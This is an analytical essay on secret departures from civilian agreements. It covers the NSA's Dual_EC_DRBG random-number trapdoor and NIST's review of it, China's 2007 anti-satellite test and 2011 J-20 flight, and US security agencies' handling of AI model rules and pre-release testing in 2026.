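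Export rules took longer to change. The United States had restricted foreign sales of strong encryption since the Cold War, and by the late 1990s members of Congress were introducing bills to loosen the limits. The controls were also becoming less useful to the NSA, because fibre-optic cables were harder to tap and foreign governments were using better encryption anyway. Kostyuk and Landau write that the agency accepted looser controls in exchange for extra money to break into computer networks. The government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000.

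Meanwhile, NIST held an open competition to choose a new general-purpose encryption standard. Cryptographers from many countries attacked the fifteen entries and published their results, and in 2001 NIST approved a design by two Belgians. Civilian policy appeared settled. American companies could sell strong encryption abroad, and NIST would choose its standards in public.

### The secret programme

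In 2000 the NSA began spending billions of dollars on a clandestine effort to keep its ability to eavesdrop, according to *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* by Ball, Borger and colleagues, which drew on Snowden's documents. Much of this was ordinary espionage, such as building fast codebreaking computers and hacking into machines to take messages before they were encrypted. The agency restricted knowledge of its successes to people cleared for a programme called Bullrun. According to a memo, British analysts who often worked beside NSA officers but had not already been briefed were "gobsmacked" when they first heard about it.

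Through the Sigint (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, which cost more than $250 million a year, the NSA also worked with technology companies, sometimes covertly, to make their widely used products "exploitable". Its 2013 budget request included the goal of influencing "policies, standards and specifications for commercial public key technologies", a common type of encryption. According to one document, the systems' security would still appear "intact" to customers and other adversaries.

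Paul Kocher, who helped design the encryption that protects web browsing, recalled that the NSA had lost the debate over Clipper and said, "And they went and did it anyway, without telling anyone."

The documents did not identify the companies involved. But Ball and colleagues reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a weakness in a standard that NIST adopted in 2006 and an international body adopted later. In one memo, the NSA called getting the standard through "a challenge in finesse" and said it eventually became the standard's "sole editor". The description fitted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that cryptographers already distrusted.

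### How the constants could give the output away

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. Physical sources of randomness are slow, so a computer usually uses an algorithm to stretch a short random number into a long sequence. Anyone who can predict that sequence can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is.

Dual_EC_DRBG stores a secret number, *s*, and uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a type of curve called an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. A computer can do this quickly, but if it has only the first point and the last, it cannot feasibly work out the number that connects them. Each round of the generator has two steps:

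1. Multiply Q by *s*, convert the resulting point to a number, drop a few bits and output the rest.
2. Multiply P by *s* and convert the result to a number, which becomes the new *s*.

Suppose that whoever chose the constants picked Q and a secret number *a*, then set P equal to *a*Q. An eavesdropper who sees one block of output can recover the point *s*Q by trying every possibility for the few missing bits. Multiplying that point by *a* gives *a*(*s*Q) = *s*(*a*Q) = *s*P, which is the generator's next secret number and determines all the later output.

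An eavesdropper who does not know *a* cannot get any further than *s*Q, and no computer can feasibly calculate *a* from P and Q. An expert can therefore prove that a trapdoor is possible but cannot tell from the constants whether the person who chose them made one.

Whoever chose the constants in Dual EC DRBG could have ruled out a trapdoor by generating them through a public random procedure. NIST's John Kelsey says in his slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the constants came from the algorithm's designers at the NSA.

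### Adoption and withdrawal

The NSA first took Dual_EC_DRBG to a banking standards committee. The public could not freely read the committee's documents, and its parent body had few university members. NIST joined the committee's work in 2003 and later based its own standard on the results. In October 2004, NIST staff asked a contact at the firm Cygnacom where Dual_EC_DRBG's constants came from. The contact replied that "NSA had told not to talk about it."

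By 2005 members of the committee and Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, knew that the constants could hide a trapdoor. Certicom applied that year for patents on both exploiting the trapdoor and avoiding it. The research website *Dual EC DRBG* concludes from the patent filings that the NSA had also been told of the problem by 2005, even if it had not known before. Kelsey recalls that the committee discussed the risk but that it "didn't seem like a real threat".

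The algorithm had other faults that should have ruled it out. It was far slower than the alternatives, and in 2006 researchers showed that its output was slightly biased. Dropping more bits from each block would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA insisted that dropping more bits was unnecessary, and NIST accepted its word. The NSA also argued that equipment already using the algorithm needed NIST certification.

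NIST published the standard in June 2006 with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators. The standard let manufacturers create their own constants by a verifiably random method, but advised using the NSA's constants and required them for certification. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody created their own.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft drew public attention to the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed that someone who knew the secret number needed only 32 bytes of output to predict the rest, as *Dual EC DRBG* explains. Programs often send that much random data unencrypted when they set up a secure connection. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that the weakness "can only be seen as a backdoor" (quoted in Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*). NIST replied to Schneier that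 it had no plans to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

The generator was slow and suspect, and might have attracted few users by itself. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms built into their products. According to Reuters, RSA's business staff, rather than its technologists, made the decision.

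Nobody knows how much traffic the generator exposed. NIST counted more than 50 certified products that included it, but some may never have used it. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, wrote that the direct damage to users may have been small but the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable", as Threatpost reported.

The clearest case of harm involves Juniper, an American maker of network equipment. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that Juniper built Dual_EC_DRBG into one of its product lines, apparently at the Defense Department's request, and that hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the algorithm's constants in 2012. The system was therefore vulnerable even to adversaries without the NSA's secret number, because they could substitute their own constants.

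NIST reopened the standard for comment in September 2013, five days after the newspaper reports, and that same month told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from its recommendations in April 2014. Cryptographers had explained the mathematics in 2007, but NIST acted only after leaked memos suggested what the NSA had intended.

### What NIST's reviewers concluded

NIST then asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to find out what had gone wrong, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, found that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment". NIST had no expert in elliptic curves on its staff, so employees deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG and spent their limited time on the parts of the standard they understood. NIST's own explanations included "misplaced trust" in the NSA, a committee that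 discounted outside criticism, and poor records.

NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought the algorithm had a trapdoor. They should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one. Anyone could have answered that question from the published algorithm, whereas the question NIST staff asked depended on the NSA's intentions, which NIST could not check. For the same reason, it was much easier to establish a breach of the ABM Treaty's rule on where radars could be located than a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

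The reviewers disagreed about who was to blame. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor but believed NIST had acted in good faith. Lipner saw no clear sign in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. The NSA held some of that information. It was reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release, and it sent nobody to the experts' meeting.

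The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that there is never absolute proof of a back door, because some innocent explanation can always be made to fit. Here, such an explanation must account for the secrecy about the constants, the refusal to fix the bias, the reported payment to RSA and the memos about finesse. Felten's conclusion seems right, although only the secret number would settle the matter.

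### Whether the NSA broke any commitment

After the newspaper reports, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that codebreaking was a publicly stated part of the NSA's mission. It said the intelligence agencies would not be doing their job if they did not try to counter their adversaries' use of encryption.

The NSA's programme arguably did not break the policy of 2000. The government had relaxed its export rules without promising that the NSA would leave the exported products alone, and it had dropped Clipper without banning back doors. The programme also had some approval from above. Clapper, as Director of National Intelligence, asked for money to "defeat adversarial cryptography" in his budget request, so the NSA had not hidden the effort as a whole from its superiors. The published documents do not show whether Clapper, his predecessors or any president knew of a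 plan to weaken a NIST standard.

The answer is a much weaker defence of what happened inside NIST. Congress had put NIST in charge of choosing civilian standards and made the NSA its adviser. An adviser that supplies a defective design without disclosing the defect is hardly giving the "technical advice and assistance" that the law described. The NSA is also responsible for protecting American communications, and federal agencies had to follow NIST's standards. A flaw in a standard therefore exposed the government's own systems to anyone who stole the secret number or replaced the constants.

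If the NSA did plant the trapdoor, the episode is closest to a departure by interpretation. The agency would have treated its authority to break codes as permission to shape the standards its own government relied on. NIST did not know of this interpretation or share it.

### Trust passed from one agency to another

NIST had sensible reasons to listen to the NSA, which knew more about encryption than anyone else in the government. NIST also points out that a 2002 law directs it to consult other agencies such as the NSA.

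The NSA's advice had sometimes been excellent. NIST's predecessor had no cryptographers on its staff when it adopted its first encryption standard in the 1970s. Changes made to the algorithm with the NSA's help puzzled outside experts, but academics later discovered a new method of attack and realised that the changes protected against it. However, the NSA had also pressed for a 56-bit key when IBM, the designer, wanted 64 bits, and every bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Officials who could not analyse the algorithm themselves could not tell which advice strengthened it and which weakened it.

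An agency in the NSA's position can influence a civilian standard through ordinary argument, without recruiting anyone inside the civilian body or overruling it. With Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA used arguments that standards officials hear all the time, such as the need to protect customers who had already bought equipment. NIST trusted the NSA and published the result under its own name, which companies trusted. Kelsey (2015) says in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the co-authors from the NSA appeared only in the acknowledgements, so readers could not easily tell that the agency had helped to write the standard.

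More experts would have helped NIST, but it had also been short of them when it ran its successful competition in the late 1990s. It learned then from rival researchers who published their attacks, so no single adviser could steer the result.

NIST has since adopted some of the same safeguards for its other work. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. Under procedures NIST finalised in March 2016, it accepts contributions to proposed standards only in writing and names any agency that helps to design one. Kelsey thought such procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual_EC_DRBG. He put more faith in independent expertise, and in NIST's staff recognising that someone on a standards committee may be trying to weaken the standard.

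## Chinese weapons tests and the civilian leadership, 2007 and 2011

On 11 January 2007 China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), destroyed a satellite with a missile while Chinese diplomats were campaigning for a treaty to keep weapons out of space. Exactly four years later, the PLA flew a new stealth fighter, the J-20, for the first time while the American defence secretary was in Beijing to see President Hu Jintao. Both times, American officials suspected that the military had not told the civilian leadership. Hu probably knew about both programmes, but there is no public proof of what he approved or whether he knew the dates.

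### Twelve days of silence

In 2007, an interceptor carried by a ground-launched missile rammed and destroyed Fengyun-1C, an ageing Chinese weather satellite 865 kilometres up. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), the collision created 3,536 pieces of debris more than 10 centimetres across, which are likely to stay in orbit for decades. The PLA had tested the same system in July 2005, without a known target, and in February 2006, when the interceptor passed near a satellite.

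The Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* notes that China gave no warning of its 2007 anti-satellite test. In *Rogue Warriors?*, the analyst James Mulvenon pieced together what followed. The Bush administration asked Beijing about the test privately, got no substantive reply, and made the test public on 18 January. The next day Liu Jianchao, a foreign ministry spokesman, told Reuters, "I really don't know; I've only seen the foreign reports." A defence ministry official also denied knowing of any test, and the Chinese ambassador in Canberra told the Australian government the same.

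The foreign ministry confirmed the test to a visiting American diplomat on 20–21 January and to the public on 23 January. Liu then said that the test was not directed at any country and that China had informed the United States and Japan (China Daily 2007), but both governments had asked about it before China informed them.

### What China had told other governments

For years, China had urged other governments to negotiate a ban on space weapons. Its proposed wording, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China’s ASAT Test*, would have barred states from putting weapons in orbit and from the "threat or use of force against outer space objects". Four successive defence white papers, from 1998 to 2004, supported a ban.

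No such treaty existed, and in February 2007 the foreign ministry said that the test had broken no international rules, according to *Space test 'did not break any rules'* (Qin, 2007). That was mostly right, although the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before an experiment that it has reason to believe could interfere harmfully with their activities in space, and China consulted nobody. The test conflicted mainly with China's declared policy, though even there a lawyer could argue that a missile fired from the ground is not a weapon in orbit, and that a government that destroys its own satellite has not used force against anyone. Other governments understandably found it hard to believe in China's campaign against space weapons when it had just tested one. State media barely covered the test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chinese Proud, Defensive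 About ASAT Test* (2007), so few people in China may have noticed the contradiction.

Someone in Beijing may have foreseen the conflict. The white paper of December 2006, published weeks before the test, left out the usual passage opposing weapons in space. Mulvenon interprets the omission as the PLA's way of giving notice. According to *China's ASAT Test* (Saunders and Lutes, 2007), some experts consulted by the US National Defense University thought it showed that different parts of the government had coordinated their policy.

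China continued its diplomatic campaign after the test, and in February 2008 it and Russia again proposed a treaty banning weapons in space. The United States rejected the proposal and announced two days later that it would shoot down a failing satellite of its own.

### Who commands the army

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the Chinese state, and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which the party leader normally chairs. In January 2007 Hu was the commission's only civilian member. The General Armaments Department answered to the commission. It developed the PLA's weapons and almost certainly conducted the satellite test.

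The foreign minister has no seat on the commission. The foreign ministry belongs to the civilian government under the premier, and the defence ministry mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command Chinese forces. A warning from weapons engineers to diplomats about a test would normally have to go up to the commission and then down through another chain of offices, and secrecy rules discouraged anyone from passing it on. Liu's ignorance on 19 January is therefore good evidence that the PLA had not briefed the foreign ministry, but weak evidence about whether Hu knew.

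### What Hu knew in 2007

Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the PLA had carried out the 2007 anti-satellite test without consulting the foreign ministry. The Space Review's *The Chinese ASAT enigma* quotes their essay in Foreign Affairs: "Beijing's right hand may not have known what its left hand was doing."

Their main evidence was the long silence and the confusion among Chinese diplomats, but they also cited two precedents. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001, military authorities on the island of Hainan gave Beijing an incomplete account. In 2003 the PLA concealed SARS cases in its hospitals from civilian authorities until a military doctor told the press. Gill and Kleiber still believed that Hu had known about the testing programme and supported it, and they did not think the army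 was out of control.

The White House was less sure. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, asked "at what level in the Chinese government are people witting, and have they approved?" He hoped foreign protests would force the matter to the attention of China's leaders.

Mulvenon considered three possibilities: that Hu knew nothing, that he knew about the programme but not the date of the test, or that he knew the date and misjudged the reaction. He thought the second was the most plausible. He also suggested watching what happened to the officers responsible, since a leader deceived by his army would probably punish somebody. Later in 2007 Chen Bingde, the head of the General Armaments Department, became chief of the general staff. Mulvenon had acknowledged that a leader might be too weak to punish his generals, but Chen's promotion is hard to explain if Hu thought Chen had hidden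 a weapons programme from him.

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Jeffrey Lewis, then at the New America Foundation, went to China several times in 2007 and spoke off the record with people who knew the programme and how officials had made decisions about it. *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens, 2007) summarises a talk in which they said that serious development began in the early 1980s. The programme was short of money until China raised defence spending across the board after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Engineers tested the weapon when it was ready, and nobody Kulacki and Lewis spoke to described the test as a message to Washington. Lewis stressed in a blog post, *Yes, Virginia, ASATs Are Threatening* (2007), that the strength of the foreign reaction had surprised the Chinese leadership.

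Hu and his colleagues may have approved the test without understanding how other countries would see it. As far as Lewis could tell, their debris estimates came from an institute affiliated with the General Armaments Department, which was conducting the test. The Space Review's *China and the US* quotes him saying the institute's staff "were not exactly independent". The estimates were fairly accurate, but Kulacki and Lewis thought officials had probably heard only that the risk of damage to another satellite would rise by about 1 per cent. That sounds small to an engineer, but a diplomat might have asked how the owners of those other satellites would feel about it.

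Foreign governments had also said nothing about the earlier tests. Dean Cheng, an analyst at the CNA Corporation, guessed that the main argument in Beijing had happened years earlier, and that by January 2007 the test was "somewhere on page 47" of a Politburo committee's agenda. Gordon and Cloud report in *U.S. Knew of China's Missile Test, but Kept Silent* that American officials knew another test was coming but did not protest, because they thought they had little leverage and did not want to reveal how much they could see. Almost everyone Lewis spoke to in China believed that an American complaint about the earlier tests might have persuaded senior leaders to cancel the January 2007 test. If they were right, the leaders knew about the programme and were divided over it.

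Gill and Kleiber's account is compatible with Kulacki and Lewis's. A China expert cited by Saunders and Lutes suggested that the people who approved anti-satellite programmes and the people who built and tested the weapons worked in separate compartments with little overlap. That would explain how leaders could approve a programme and still have no statement ready when it succeeded. China had handled its first nuclear test in 1964 much better, issuing a carefully prepared statement the same day. Most participants in the university's discussion thought Hu had almost certainly approved the overall programme, and some thought he had approved each test.

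The satellite test was therefore probably an authorised departure from China's declared policy, and the PLA and the party leadership probably concealed it from the diplomats who explained that policy abroad. The main weakness in this conclusion is that Kulacki and Lewis relied on insiders who had reason to say that their superiors had approved the test and that it threatened nobody. Kulacki and Lewis themselves said it was impossible to assess China's intentions from the information available.

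### The J-20 and Gates's account

The J-20's first flight broke no treaty or declared policy, but it revived the question of how much the PLA told Hu. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, had come to Beijing to repair relations between the two militaries, and on the afternoon of 11 January 2011 he asked Hu about the flight. A senior American defence official said afterwards that neither Hu nor the other Chinese civilians in the room had known about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011). Hu then confirmed the flight to Gates, saying it had been planned in advance and was unrelated to his visit. The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011) pointed out that state media also insisted the timing was a coincidence, but did not respond to the claim that Hu had been unaware.

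Gates's account became more severe. The day after the flight, he played down talk of a rift and said only that the civilian leadership "seemed surprised by the test", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Gates at the Great Wall of China* (2011). Two days later, in Tokyo, he described a worrying "disconnect" and mentioned the 2007 satellite test as another example. But he also said he had "no doubt" that Hu and the civilian leadership held ultimate authority over the military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011).

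While promoting his memoir in 2014, Gates said that Hu "did not have strong control" of the PLA. In the book, he also asserted that the military had carried out the 2007 test without the senior leadership's knowledge. Gates may simply have felt free to be blunt after leaving office. But Kulacki (2014), in *Robert Gates on China*, found too little information in the book to tell whether Gates's suspicions were justified.

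Hu almost certainly knew that the aircraft existed. Photographs had been circulating online for weeks, and Gates had discussed the jet with reporters on his way to Beijing. RANE's *A Chinese Flight Test and U.S. Demands* (2011) found the story of Hu's surprise even harder to believe than his claim that the timing was a coincidence. It is more plausible that he did not know the jet would fly that day. Presidents do not approve every test flight, but somebody should have warned Hu before he met Gates. Garamone's *Gates* reported that Gates had met Chinese defence officials the day before, so the military knew about the visit.

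Hu also had a reason to look surprised. The Diplomat's *Robert Gates Worries About China’s Growing Military* (2014) observed that blaming a rogue general suits both governments, because it damages relations less than concluding that China's leaders ordered a provocation. Krasner had made a similar point about American presidents.

### How little is on the public record

Nobody outside China has a decision paper for either test. The public evidence consists mainly of official statements, anonymous interviews and American officials' impressions of Hu in one meeting. One of the people who spoke to Kulacki and Lewis later faced recriminations for doing so. By comparison, the Soviet archives contain letters and draft denials with officials' names on them, and senior scientists defected from the germ-weapons programme and described it. The NSA programmes are documented in court opinions, an inspectors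 general's report and sworn testimony.

Chinese publications on anti-satellite technology are a poor source of information. Kulacki and his colleagues examined 1,500 articles published in China between 1971 and 2007 that mentioned the technology. They classed 49 per cent as general reviews and 16 per cent as political polemics. Only 6 per cent dealt with technical questions, and American analysts tended to overlook those. The Pentagon's reports to Congress in 2003 and 2004 said that China was developing "parasitic" microsatellites to attack larger spacecraft. Kulacki traced the claim to a Chinese blogger who had made it up.

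American sensors detected the satellite test and the preparations for it, but they could not show who had authorised it.

### Control under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping replaced Hu as party leader and chairman of the military commission in November 2012. A year later China declared an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea, requiring foreign aircraft to identify themselves. Gates said that under Hu one could have blamed the PLA for such a step, but now "you've got to assume President Xi approved that" (*Xi Jinping has firmer grip on PLA than Hu Jintao did*, South China Morning Post).

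In January 2016 Xi replaced the PLA's four general departments, including the armaments department, with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the commission. The PLA also put more emphasis on the "chairman responsibility system", under which the chairman has the final say on military matters. These changes gave Xi more direct authority over weapons development, but the foreign minister still had no seat on the commission.

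The question of what the leader knew came up again in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States and an American fighter shot it down. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, while the United States said it was for surveillance. In June, President Joe Biden said Xi had not known where the balloon was. Biden offered no more public evidence for this than Gates had in 2011, and he too was trying to improve relations with Beijing.

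Xi has since removed many of the PLA's most senior officers. The party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, in 2024 over bribery. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and the PLA's newspaper accused him of undermining the chairman responsibility system. Both men had run the equipment department that replaced the General Armaments Department. Xi can evidently dismiss generals whom Hu might have had to tolerate. But he had promoted both men, and if the accusations are true, he was slow to find out what they were doing.

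## US security agencies and AI rules in 2026

Several of the main AI laws exempt intelligence services and armed forces in their published text. The more contested American episodes of 2026 concern policies that did apply to security agencies. The NSA reportedly used a model from a company that the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. It also reportedly delayed the release of models after President Trump had announced that government testing would be voluntary. Most of the evidence for both comes from unnamed sources.

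### Exemptions in the published text

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so private contractors can rely on it as well as ministries. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act applies again if an intelligence service lends its system to the police for ordinary criminal cases, but perhaps only the service and the police will know about the loan.

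The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. But the convention does not require parties to show each other that their activities meet this condition.

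Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate part for the intelligence services, which includes rules on decisions made by computer alone. The services can set aside most of these rules, and the regulator's power to inspect them, when national security requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that it does, although a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal.

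A programme covered by such an exemption does not depart from a civilian agreement. Soviet germ-weapons scientists broke a treaty that applied to them, whereas a European intelligence service that secretly builds an AI system to choose surveillance targets does not break the AI Act. The service may still have to obey surveillance statutes and the constitution, but it is exempt from the Act's checks. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must document how it works, register it and open its files to regulators, while an intelligence service can use similar software to rank people for surveillance without meeting any of these requirements.

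The exemption also makes real breaches harder to find. A regulator who hears of a secret AI project in a defence ministry cannot easily learn whether its purpose is exclusively military, because the evidence is inside the project. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness because its prohibitions also depend on purpose.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The White House budget office's 2025 instructions on federal agencies' use of AI similarly exclude national security systems, for which presidents issue separate directives.

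President Trump signed a new national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026. It told security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of President Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), described Biden's memorandum as outdated and said it had burdened the agencies with "ideological mandates". Trump's memorandum also ordered a new Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons.

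Two other provisions affect the companies that supply the models. Agencies must make sure that no company or other party can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agency heads are to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A developer that disputes how the government uses its model therefore risks losing its government business.

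The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. EPIC was criticising the policy itself. A president who publishes a looser rule has changed the civilian agreement, and agencies that move faster under the new rule are following it. The memorandum was at least public, so its critics could read it within days.

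### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon disagreed early in 2026 over the terms of a contract they were renegotiating. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for developing autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered firms that work with the military to remove the company's software from that work.

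That spring Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for wider release. In April Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model. One said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too, and one said the NSA was among the organisations whose access Anthropic had not announced. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, the NSA did not reply, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

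An earlier Axios report, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, gives it some support. An unnamed administration official said, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic," and also said that every agency "except War" (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War) wanted to. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because half of the country's 18 intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon. The official may have meant the Pentagon's leadership, in which case the agencies under it were not following their leaders' position.

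Neither side has published the details that would show whether the NSA broke the Pentagon's policy. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed up to six months for the changeover when he announced the cut-off, so an agency could still have been running older Anthropic software in April without defying him. Adopting a new model is harder to describe as part of winding down. But the ban applied to contracts, and the NSA may have had Mythos under some other arrangement.

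The Pentagon said it was worried that Anthropic might not be available when the military needed it. Other organisations with access to Mythos were mostly using it to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems. If the NSA was doing the same, it could have lost access overnight without endangering any operation. In that case, it would be consistent to refuse to rely on Anthropic in a war but still use its model to check a network. The government's position in court was still awkward because, as Axios pointed out, it was arguing that use of Anthropic's tools threatened national security while the military used more of them.

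Courts have since disagreed about the designation, which the government had made under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November. The cases are about whether the Pentagon could impose the designation, and neither outcome would establish who let the NSA use Mythos.

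Political leaders most likely approved or tolerated the NSA's use of Mythos. White House officials were negotiating wider access to it that same month, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the president's chief of staff and the treasury secretary to discuss this. If Hegseth also knew, the NSA's use was an authorised departure from a policy that his department was defending in court. If he did not, the NSA bypassed its own department, perhaps with encouragement from the White House. Outsiders cannot tell which happened from the accounts of two anonymous sources, and the NSA's lawyers may have thought the ban did not cover this kind of use.

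### A voluntary scheme with a classified threshold

Biden's memorandum, signed in October 2024, had already told the NSA to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with hacking. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the agency a larger role. Trump declared in the order's opening section, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that his administration would not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order then set up a procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking:

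1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a new model meets that threshold, and the NSA's director decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

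*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Other lawyers doubted the scheme would feel optional. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form", and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* noted that the order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

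The government already had a civilian body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI tested models before release and published some of its findings. Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they put the new scheme in place, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had given CAISI's job to a new group. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, to fifteen officials, but not to the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

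When NIST adopted the suspect random-number generator in 2006, the NSA was formally only its adviser. Under the June order, the NSA's director makes the decision, and the civilian body has at least temporarily lost its means of reporting its findings to the public.

By August the administration had finished the detailed framework but classified it. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on an Axios report with three unnamed sources, says that models are kept in secure environments during the 30-day review, and that the developer's employees have limited use of them in that time. Models whose developers release the weights (the internal numbers needed to run the model) are exempt.

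The NSA acknowledged its involvement. At a public event on 27 August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models" (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). He did not name the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) or say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model. Anyone following the subject in August would have known that the NSA was running voluntary tests, but would have had no reason to think that it was stopping releases.

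### Models held back

In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not explain why officials kept it hidden.

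VandeHei does not attribute these statements to anyone, even an anonymous official. He had spent the week travelling between Washington and San Francisco, so he presumably heard them from people in government or at the companies, but readers cannot tell how many there were or which side they were on. He does not identify the models, say when the government intervened, or name any legal power it used.

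In one public intervention, the administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company released in June. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* recounts. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) attributes the order to fears that China would get access and to a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Nearly 150 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Anthropic restored access after weeks of negotiation.

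Within two weeks of an order that ruled out licensing, the government had shown that it could take a model off the market. It acted openly, so its critics could organise against it. VandeHei's use of "several" suggests that there were other cases, before or after this one, that were not announced.

In July a White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve or reject AI model releases. The official said that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the CNBC report, does not name the official. It also mentions that OpenAI had agreed to limit new models to trusted partners in response to government requests.

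The denial and VandeHei's report could both be accurate on a narrow reading of "voluntary". Suppose the NSA tells a company that it is worried about the company's new model, and the company postpones the release. The White House can call that the company's decision, while an employee who had been ready to launch the model would probably call it a rejection. Whether the delay was voluntary depends on what would have happened if the company had gone ahead. By the summer of 2026, developers had seen the Pentagon blacklist one company after a contract dispute and the White House restrict that company's models by order. They had also read a memorandum directing agencies to drop suppliers whose conduct was out of line with policy. In those circumstances, a request from the NSA would be hard to refuse, even if the agency meant it only as advice.

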